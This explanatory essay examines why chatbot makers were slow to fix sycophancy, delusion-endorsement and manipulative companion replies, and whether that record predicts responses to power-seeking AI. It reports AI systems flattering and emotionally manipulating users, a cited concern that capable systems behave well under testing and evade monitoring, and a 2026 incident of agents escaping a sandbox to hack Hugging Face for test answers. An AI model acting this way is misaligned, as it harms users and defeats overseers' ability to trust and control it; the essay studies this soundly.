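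Outside data show that people were using the app less. *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?*, by Apptopia, a firm that estimates app use, reports that Americans' average use fell 27 percent, from 28 minutes a day on 30 July 2025, a week before GPT-5 came out, to 20.5 minutes by late October. Among the youngest adults, the average fell from 31 minutes to 18.

GPT-5's colder manner may have caused some of this, but the timing also fits other causes. Apptopia dates the plateau in daily users to early September, a month after GPT-5's release, and says growth resumed after an earlier plateau in the winter of 2024–25. Competitors were also improving. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent and xAI's Grok from 1.6 to 15.2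 percent. Grok's growth gives some reason to doubt that customers will avoid unsafe chatbots, since a later Grok model often endorsed users' delusions. But people may have chosen Grok for many reasons unrelated to safety.

Altman also declared a "code red" in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he told staff to delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. The delay to advertising suggests that OpenAI was not interested only in immediate income, though it may have been worried about losing users. The improvements he wanted included speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. OpenAI has declared a code red more than once, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), in which the company's research chief, Mark Chen, describes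 these alarms as a way to focus everyone on one goal.

The record does not show that OpenAI undid its safety work to meet the 5 percent goal, which would have been strong evidence for the profit explanation. OpenAI released its largest measured improvement for users in distress on 3 October, in the same month as the Code Orange. GPT-5.4, released five months later, rarely endorsed delusions. The changes that followed the Code Orange, such as a warmer default tone, gave ordinary users what they had asked for. Commercial pressure seems to have done much more to protect behaviour that most people enjoy than to correct behaviour that mainly hurts a few.

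### Whether flattery brings people back

OpenAI has never published how much more often people returned to HH, so the best public evidence comes from experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

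People who got the flattering replies rated them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the two experiments with comparable figures, they trusted the source 6 to 9 percent more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return. In the live conversations, flattery raised people's rated likelihood of returning by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.88). The same replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer the behaviour that harms them.

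The comparison probably exaggerates what an honest chatbot would lose. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers told one model in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people would rather return to a chatbot that supports them than to one that condemns them whatever they say. A tactful chatbot that disagreed only when there was reason to might do nearly as well as the flattering one. The experiments had no neutral model, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

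One of the experiments also compared warm, human-sounding replies with machine-like ones. After the researchers corrected for the number of effects they were testing, tone made no significant difference to whether people wanted to return. If this holds for long relationships, OpenAI will find it hard to match GPT-4o's appeal with a friendly but honest chatbot, because people came back for the agreement. But participants read only one short reply about somebody else's dispute, which is very different from months of talking to GPT-4o.

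### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps depend even more on people coming back, since they sell the relationship itself. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the app's chatbot and then saying goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged whether the reply tried to keep the user there by emotional means, such as by making them feel guilty.

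Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies to goodbyes were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to serve a public purpose as well as its owners), and it sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the profit explanation, but one app is weak evidence, and Flourish differs from the rest in purpose as well as income. Chai carried advertisements and still had the lowest rate of the other five. The study also can't show that any company planned these replies. A language model playing a clingy lover may produce them because it learned from stories in which clingy lovers talk this way.

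The replies keep people talking. In another experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

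| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by force | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

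De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. The multiple is so high because people who got the neutral reply wrote almost nothing more, and the most effective tactic kept people for only about 80 extra seconds. Some stayed out of curiosity, some out of anger, and many to be polite, but not because they enjoyed it. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

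Replies that used force or pleading made people much more likely to say they would quit, which gives a company a commercial reason to remove them. But the most effective tactic, hinting that there was something left to say, had no detectable effect on people's intention to quit, warn others or see the company sued. Customers' reactions would therefore tend to push companies to remove the crude manipulation but leave the subtle kind in place. This could change if people learned to recognise the subtle kind, since a 2026 summary from the HBS AI Institute says curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they sensed an intent to manipulate them.

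Character.AI, Replika and Chai had all faced public warnings about vulnerable users by the time of the study, so these replies are an example of slow correction. However, keeping someone in a chat for another minute is a much smaller harm than those alleged in the lawsuits, and nobody has shown that it leads to them.

### Growth with safer models

The best evidence against the profit explanation is that ChatGPT kept growing after it became safer. It had just over 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and reportedly about 1.2 billion by September 2026, an increase of around 70 percent. Whatever OpenAI lost by making its chatbot less agreeable was evidently not enough to stop that growth.

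OpenAI might still have grown faster with a more flattering chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the company had trouble keeping subscribers. The same report attributes missed sales targets partly to Anthropic's gains in coding and business customers, which have little to do with flattery. OpenAI's growth does show that it could afford the fixes. If it expected a disastrous loss of users in the spring of 2025, it was mistaken, but it could still have delayed the fixes for that reason.

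### When delay pays

Lawsuits are supposed to change this calculation by making harm expensive. A simple model shows when they would. Suppose a company cares only about money and is deciding whether to put off a fix for another month. Delay pays if

$$m s > r q D$$

where $m$ is the monthly profit per user and $s$ is the share of it that the fix would cost. On the other side, $r$ is the chance that the unfixed behaviour seriously harms a given user that month, $q$ is the chance that such a harm ends in a payout, and $D$ is the average payout including legal costs. The number of users cancels out, because a bigger company gains more from delay but also harms more people.

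In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 500 million users and earns $1 a month from each. Fixing a harmful behaviour would cost 1 percent of that revenue each month, so every month of delay saves the company $5 million. The behaviour seriously harms one user in 100 million each month, or five people, and one of those five cases ends in a payout. Delay is therefore profitable as long as the average payout is below $5 million.

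If the harm is half as common, the payout has to average $10 million before delay becomes unprofitable. A company therefore has less financial reason to fix a rarer harm quickly, even if each case is just as terrible. Payouts also come years later, while a manager with a target for daily users has to meet it by the end of the year.

The type of fix matters even more. Suppose the company can change how the chatbot treats people who show signs of delusion, without changing other users' conversations, at a cost of 0.01 percent of profit. Delaying that fix by a month would save only $50,000, less than the cost of almost any lawsuit. On these assumptions, profit could explain a long delay in reducing general flattery, but not in stopping a chatbot from endorsing delusions once the company knows how to do so without annoying other users. OpenAI's uneven progress fits this fairly well.

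Government penalties could cost more than private claims. If three months' delay carried a 5 percent chance of a $2 billion penalty, about the sum Oregon is seeking from OpenAI, the expected cost would be $33 million a month, more than six times the gain from delay in the first example. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement the month after 42 attorneys general complained about delusional outputs. The timing suggests the complaint may have contributed, but OpenAI said the reason was low use.

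Character.AI's subscriptions brought in about $2.5 million a month in 2025, and about a tenth of its American accounts belonged to declared minors. If minors also provided a tenth of subscription revenue, which is probably an overestimate, losing all of them would have cost the company $250,000 a month, or about $3.3 million over the 13 months between Megan Garcia's lawsuit and the end of open-ended chat for minors. A single wrongful-death verdict could exceed that, so the delay made little financial sense on subscription income alone. But from the summer of 2025 the company was also looking for investors or a buyer, and its large, devoted audience was much of what it had to offer them.

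## Whether rare and disputed harm explains the delay

A company can also be slow to correct a harm because it cannot see the harm or doubts that its product is responsible. Both explanations apply to OpenAI to some extent. In early 2025 it was not searching conversations for signs of distress, and researchers still have not established that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide.

### How common the warning signs are

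In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of its users show such signs. Its safety team had analysed a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | People | Share of messages |
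|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Someone with two of these signs is counted in two rows. The figures cover possible signs rather than diagnoses, and many of these people would have been unwell even if they had never used ChatGPT. The number at risk may be much larger than the number showing signs in any one week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

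OpenAI describes its method only in outline. It wrote guides to what a worrying conversation looks like, asked clinicians to check them, and measured how often real conversations matched. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives a better idea of how this works. The researchers used a language model to check each conversation for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If a theme was present, they then used the model to answer narrower questions about it, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. This produced about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them.

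The difficulty with rare signs is that false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose 100 messages in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's 0.01 percent. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages will flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Analysts can correct for this if they know how often the detector makes each kind of mistake:

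$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}$$

Here $s$ is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. In the example, the detector flags 0.109 percent of messages, and the formula correctly gives 0.01 percent. But if the analysts thought $f$ was 0.09 percent when it was really 0.1 percent, they would get 0.021 percent, about twice the true figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot, and those numbers could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two.

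### Why ordinary testing missed them

If 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 50 percent chance of including none of them. A tester would need about 4,300 users to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The tester would learn little from that one case without reading the whole conversation, which might have gone on for weeks.

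Rare harm is also hard to see in averages. If all of these users had stopped using ChatGPT during an A/B test, the share of people returning would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points. Some of them probably came back more often, so the harm would have shown up in the results as a small improvement.

However, testers can find a rare harm without sampling users at random. They can pretend to be a deluded user, much as researchers later did with Spiral-Bench. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI still had no such test in April 2025. Rarity is an even weaker excuse for Character.AI, where reporters found many characters devoted to suicide just by looking for them.

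With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI could also have measured a rare effect directly. Suppose it had given the old version of a model to 100,000 people and the new version to another 100,000. In a week, about 70 people in the first group would show signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version doubled that number, the second group would have about 140. Even if the system for detecting these signs wrongly flagged another 100 people in each group, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. Detecting a smaller effect would take a longer trial or larger groups, and OpenAI had enough users for larger groups.

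OpenAI also had most of the tools. Phang and colleagues tested their method on almost 400,000 conversations from October and November 2024, about half a year before OpenAI released HH. Their five themes did not include delusions, so the study could not have revealed that problem by itself. They did find that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and they advised looking at specific groups of users as well as overall averages. But in April 2025, OpenAI chose HH largely on overall averages.

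OpenAI was unlikely to come across the problem by accident because it was rare, but that does little to explain why the company was not looking for it.

### What a count of cases can prove

Even a company that finds many psychotic users cannot tell from their number whether its product made them ill. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of how many adults aged 18 to 64 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. The pooled rate was 26.6 per 100,000 people per year. Applied to ChatGPT's weekly users, this gives

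$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{26.6}{100{,}000} \approx 213{,}000$$

About 213,000 users a year, or 4,100 a week, would be expected to have a first psychotic episode even if ChatGPT had no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 176,000 to 254,000, but the real uncertainty is wider because results varied greatly between places and nearly four-fifths of the studies behind the pooled rate came from Europe. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* found a rate of 31.2 per 100,000 in East Anglia, a largely rural part of England. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* found a rate of 63.1 in two London boroughs, which would mean about 505,000 new cases a year among 800 million people. The pooled rate also leaves out teenagers and people over 64, some of whom use ChatGPT.

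Many of these people would be using ChatGPT while they became ill, and some would tell it about their delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases. That is about 0.14 percent of the first episodes expected in a single year. Coincidence could easily account for 300 or even 3,000 people becoming psychotic while using a chatbot.

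But the same calculation shows that a serious effect could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the rate of first episodes of psychosis among its users by 5 percent, about 10,600 more people would become psychotic each year. This increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in the expected number of cases, so it would probably not show up in national health statistics.

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people a week includes people who have been ill for years, people with mania and some false alarms, so the gap between it and the expected 4,100 new cases does not show that ChatGPT causes psychosis. To find out whether a chatbot causes psychosis, researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used different versions.

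### The sceptics' case

Many clinicians doubt the label "AI psychosis". *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (Clegg, 2025), a news feature in a medical journal, calls it imprecise because it implies that AI causes a diagnosable disorder, and says "the science is still out". *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, says case reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

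Sceptics also point out that people have long built new technology into their delusions. Radio and television shaped the content of some people's delusions without necessarily causing their illness. A man who would once have believed that a newsreader was sending him messages might now believe that a chatbot is. An encouraging reply may also do less harm than it seems to, because contradicting a delusion often fails to dispel it.

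Other cases have an obvious cause besides the chatbot. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Without it, he might have become just as ill, but he might also have accepted treatment sooner.

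The sceptics are right that there is no good evidence for a new disease. Their comparison with television is less convincing, because a television cannot reply to a frightened viewer and confirm his fears. A chatbot can also worsen an illness it did not cause, and this may make an episode fatal that the person would otherwise have survived.

### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

OpenAI makes a similar argument about suicide in its answer to Adam Raine's parents. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company blames his misuse of the product and calls his use "unforeseeable". According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used it, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had worsened his depression. OpenAI also says the family's complaint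 quotes his chats selectively. The full logs are sealed, so the public cannot check either side's account.

The company also relies on its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm and tell them not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, even accusing Adam of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

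Adam's history is a serious reason to doubt that ChatGPT was the only cause. ChatGPT may still have made a difference, because someone who already has suicidal thoughts may be especially affected by what a confidant tells him. A court could find that both his history and ChatGPT contributed.

The claim that his use was unforeseeable is much weaker. OpenAI trains its models to direct suicidal users to crisis lines, and in October 2025 it described its safety tests for suicide and self-harm as longstanding. These preparations show that the company expects such conversations, even if its terms of service forbid them.

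### How a rational person could be misled

Chandra and colleagues asked whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead someone who was neither ill nor careless. They simulated a user who is trying to decide between two possibilities, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and who starts out thinking that each is equally likely. In the simulation vaccines are safe. Each round goes as follows:

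1. The user states an opinion. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 30 percent of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, even if it has to make the evidence up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly.
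4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine evidence with an earlier belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is honest.

Every claim multiplies the odds of the possibility it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, 12 more claims for the false belief than for the true one make her 99 percent sure of the false one, because the odds are then $1.5^{12}$, or about 130 to 1. The more she believes something, the more often she states it and the more often the chatbot supports it, which strengthens her belief further.

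The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99 percent sure of the false belief with an honest chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies misled significantly more users than an honest one.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning users that it might flatter them both helped, but neither solved the problem. A chatbot that never made anything up could still mislead users by choosing which true facts to mention. Warnings made false certainty much rarer and worked best against extreme flattery, which was easy to spot. For warned users, a chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that lied, because selective truth is harder to detect.

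The simulation shows that sycophancy can lead to confident false beliefs without mental illness or bad reasoning. It can't show how often this happens to real people, who also talk to friends, read the news and take time over their decisions. A confident false belief is also not the same as psychosis.

The odds a user starts with also matter. Few people begin by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that they live in a simulated world. A user who gave it one chance in a thousand would mention it in only about one round in a thousand, so the chatbot could rarely encourage it. Someone already inclined to believe it would be in much greater danger. This fits the view in Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, that the harm arises when a vulnerable user talks to a sycophantic chatbot.

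### Evidence from real conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of feedback in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had become delusional while using them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages, and the users in 15.3 percent of theirs.

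The researchers then tried to predict each label from the earlier ones. In their model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades over the following turns. For a user's message, the prediction is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{u} z_{u} + \beta_{c} z_{c}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion and $\alpha$ sets the user's usual rate. The terms $z_u$ and $z_c$ measure the fading influence of the user's and the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and each $\beta$ is the strength of that influence. If chatbots only echo their users, removing the chatbot's term should make little difference. In fact the predictions became significantly worse without it.

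A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier replies had the largest influence on it overall. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written, which kept the delusion going for long stretches. Developers therefore need to test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, in addition to trying to prevent the first one.

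This is better evidence than a count of cases because it tracks the order of events. But something outside the conversation could still explain the pattern. A user who hadn't slept for three days might write wilder messages, draw wilder replies and then get worse from lack of sleep. All 19 people had come forward as victims of chatbots, so the results may not hold for anyone else. The labels were also often wrong. When the language model marked a user message as delusional, at least two of three human raters disagreed about a third of the time. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would be the best test but would be unethical because it would mean trying to make people delusional.

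### The trial of 981 people

OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised experiment on less dangerous outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

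For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those given personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. Because the study assigned people to these groups at random, the comparisons are fairly good evidence that a chatbot's design and the subject of the conversation affect people.

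The finding that heavy users fared worse is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not decide how long anyone talked. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

The trial provides almost no evidence about severe harm. It did not measure delusions or compare a flattering model with an honest one, and participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent, a group of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The absence of a disaster among them therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe for someone who talks to it for four hours a day.

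### What doctors have recorded

Clinical records cover people whom small trials miss. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have made 38 patients' conditions worse, most often by worsening their delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, believes many more cases went undetected because doctors had not written them down. In 2023, before such cases became widely known, he had suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. That makes his explanation more convincing than one invented afterwards, but it does not prove that chatbots caused the harm.

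The most detailed American study so far, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), searched notes on 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and to have set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

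Seventeen of the 28 (61 percent) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. People may be especially easy to influence when they are first becoming ill. But doctors may also ask new patients more questions about recent habits. In addition, 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point, so most had some history of mental health problems.

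Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases were recorded after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. This fits the view that GPT-4o was unusually dangerous, but more than half of the study period fell after that date. ChatGPT was also gaining users, and doctors were hearing more about the problem.

Their comparison with OpenAI's data is less convincing. They say their rate of 0.013 percent agrees with OpenAI's finding that 0.01 percent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, but the first figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of messages, so the match is a coincidence. Their rate is also probably too low, because it counts only cases in which a doctor happened to record chatbot use.

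*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) collected 35 published cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. Like the hospital studies, these cases do not show what would have happened without the chatbot use.

The evidence makes it likely that sycophantic chatbots worsen delusions in some people who are already ill or becoming ill. It is much less clear that they make healthy people psychotic. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people they harm in either way.

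### Whether doubt justified waiting

A family suing over a death has to show that the chatbot contributed to it. Doubt about causation has probably slowed correction by making these lawsuits harder to win, and so weakening one source of pressure on the companies.

A company needs much less proof to decide what its own product should write. Before it released HH, OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid. In October 2025 it added an explicit rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress, and called this one of its "longstanding goals". Even before that rule, ChatGPT was plainly breaking the one against sycophancy when it told users that they had made world-changing discoveries. OpenAI could treat those replies as a fault whether or not they had made anyone ill, just as it had withdrawn HH within days without proof that it had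 harmed anyone.

Uncertainty also reduces the expected benefit of a fix without removing it. Suppose a company thinks a behaviour has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and that if it is, a fix would prevent 20 serious injuries a month. Waiting a month would then lead to six more serious injuries on average. Waiting would be reasonable only if the fix itself did comparable harm.

Some fixes might themselves cause harm. If a company alerted relatives or the police every time the detector in the earlier example flagged a message, 11 of every 12 alerts would be false. Cutting off a dependent user can cause distress, and a chatbot that bluntly contradicts a delusion may only drive the person away. A company has good reason to consult clinicians and run tests before it takes such steps, and OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on its October update. Training a model to flatter people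 less is much less risky, because a healthy user who gets a more sober answer loses very little.

Østergaard says it is difficult to prove that chatbots cause psychological harm, but that enough is known to call them risky for people with severe mental illness. Despite this uncertainty, he says governments should stop leaving companies to judge whether their own products are safe.

Rare harm is hard to detect and measure, which probably explains part of the five months between OpenAI's post of May 2025 and the October update, since the company had to define the problem and build tests for it. That difficulty does not explain why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August, because the company could have kept the older model out of ChatGPT without detecting any vulnerable users.

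## Whether the lesson carries over to AI systems that seek power

OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o for six months after showing it could withdraw the model in a day. This is good evidence of how a company treats a popular product that harms a few of its users, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if one of its AI systems started taking control of other people's computers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user, and says it is unclear whether such outputs foreshadow behaviour that could contribute to a loss of human control. The chatbot record is more relevant to whether people who were slow to correct one kind of AI failure would be slow to correct another than to how AI systems will behave. Carlsmith's fifth premise, to which he gives a 40 percent chance, is that people would fail to stop AI systems'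 power-seeking before it disempowered humanity.

### How the two kinds of failure differ

The table compares the chatbot harms with an AI system that gains power its makers did not intend it to have. The last column shows which of the two would be easier to correct if the difference in that row were the only one.

| Feature | Chatbot harms | An AI system gaining power | Easier to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
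| Who is harmed | Vulnerable users and their families | The developer and other companies first, perhaps everyone later | Power-seeking |
| Visibility | Private conversations, with harm that emerges over months | Obvious if the system is clumsy, hidden if it is skilful | Depends on the system |
| Whether users like it | Many enjoy flattery, and some fought to keep it | Few would, though they may like the system's other work | Power-seeking |
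| Whether it pays the developer | Flattery probably brings people back | The misbehaviour is costly, but the abilities behind it sell | Power-seeking |
| Concealment and resistance | None | Likely in a capable system | Chatbot harms |
| Whether the harm can be undone | Deaths cannot, but a company can withdraw the model | Perhaps not, once copies have spread or people have lost control | Chatbot harms |

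Counting the rows would be misleading, because one difference can outweigh all the others. For example, if a system hides its behaviour well enough, its owner can do little to stop it, however much they want to.

### An owner with every reason to act

When ChatGPT encouraged someone's delusion, OpenAI kept the subscription and the user was often delighted. An AI system that takes money or computing capacity without permission would probably be taking it from its developer or another company with lawyers and security staff. That company would have a business reason to stop the system, even without a court case.

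This is a serious reason to think the chatbot record overstates the danger, because the worst delays, at OpenAI and Character.AI, happened when the companies were unwilling to act. Such delays should mostly disappear if the owner is alarmed and no customers are pleading for the behaviour to continue.

However, an owner may still want a system despite hating its misbehaviour. Carlsmith imagines intelligent chimpanzees that can design vaccines and win elections for people. Even those who suspected the chimpanzees might one day seize power would struggle to do without them during a pandemic, and anyone who refused to use them would lose to rivals who did. The abilities that let an AI agent get around an obstacle it should have respected also account for much of its value to customers.

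### A system that works against correction

The chatbots were easy to correct in one important way, since GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from withdrawing it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that chatbots do not seem to plan to cause psychosis. They write that when ChatGPT had a hedge fund manager under its influence, it did not try to persuade him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. Correction still took months, so people may do worse against a system that tries to avoid being corrected.

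Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with nuclear accidents. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or prevent the clean-up the way a power-seeking system would.

Deception could also spoil the measurements that showed chatbots improving. When Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations to GPT-5.4, they could reasonably assume that it would treat a real user similarly. Carlsmith thinks a capable system with long-term objectives might behave well in tests so that its developer would release it. A fall in the measured rate of bad behaviour would then be weak evidence of improvement. He adds that a system aware enough to see the benefits of power may be nearly aware enough to avoid getting caught. In that case, the period in which systems seek power openly could be very short.

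This worry has some experimental support. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites work in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor.

A system that planned ahead might also cultivate people's affection on purpose to gain allies. Users' attachment to GPT-4o was enough to bring it back within a week, though nobody has shown that the model sought that result. Carlsmith includes persuasion and wider social influence among the ways an AI system might gain power.

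The strength of this argument depends on how capable the first power-seeking systems are. Weak ones would probably hide their behaviour badly, as small children lie badly, and developers could practise catching them. But Carlsmith warns that catching a child's lies is poor preparation for catching those of an adult much cleverer than you.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

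It is debatable whether the July incident was power-seeking. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who study the year's incidents using criminology, would call the agents deviant but not criminal. They argue that pressure to reach a goal can lead to such rule-breaking, without any criminal intent, when legitimate means are blocked. That sounds more like cheating than an attempt to seize power. But Carlsmith's examples of warning shots include AI systems that break out of contained environments and gain unauthorised access to resources. The July incident fits both, so it is a much closer comparison to power-seeking than flattery is.

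OpenAI responded quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and announced its involvement two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. By 18 August it had also paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release next for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing capacity as the activity being monitored.

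The amounts of money do not explain why OpenAI moved faster here than it had with GPT-4o. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts' estimates that the computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. GPT-4o's last subscribers would have brought in roughly $2 million a month, or about $12 million over six months. OpenAI spent a similar sum within weeks on an acute failure and also accepted costly delays to its research.

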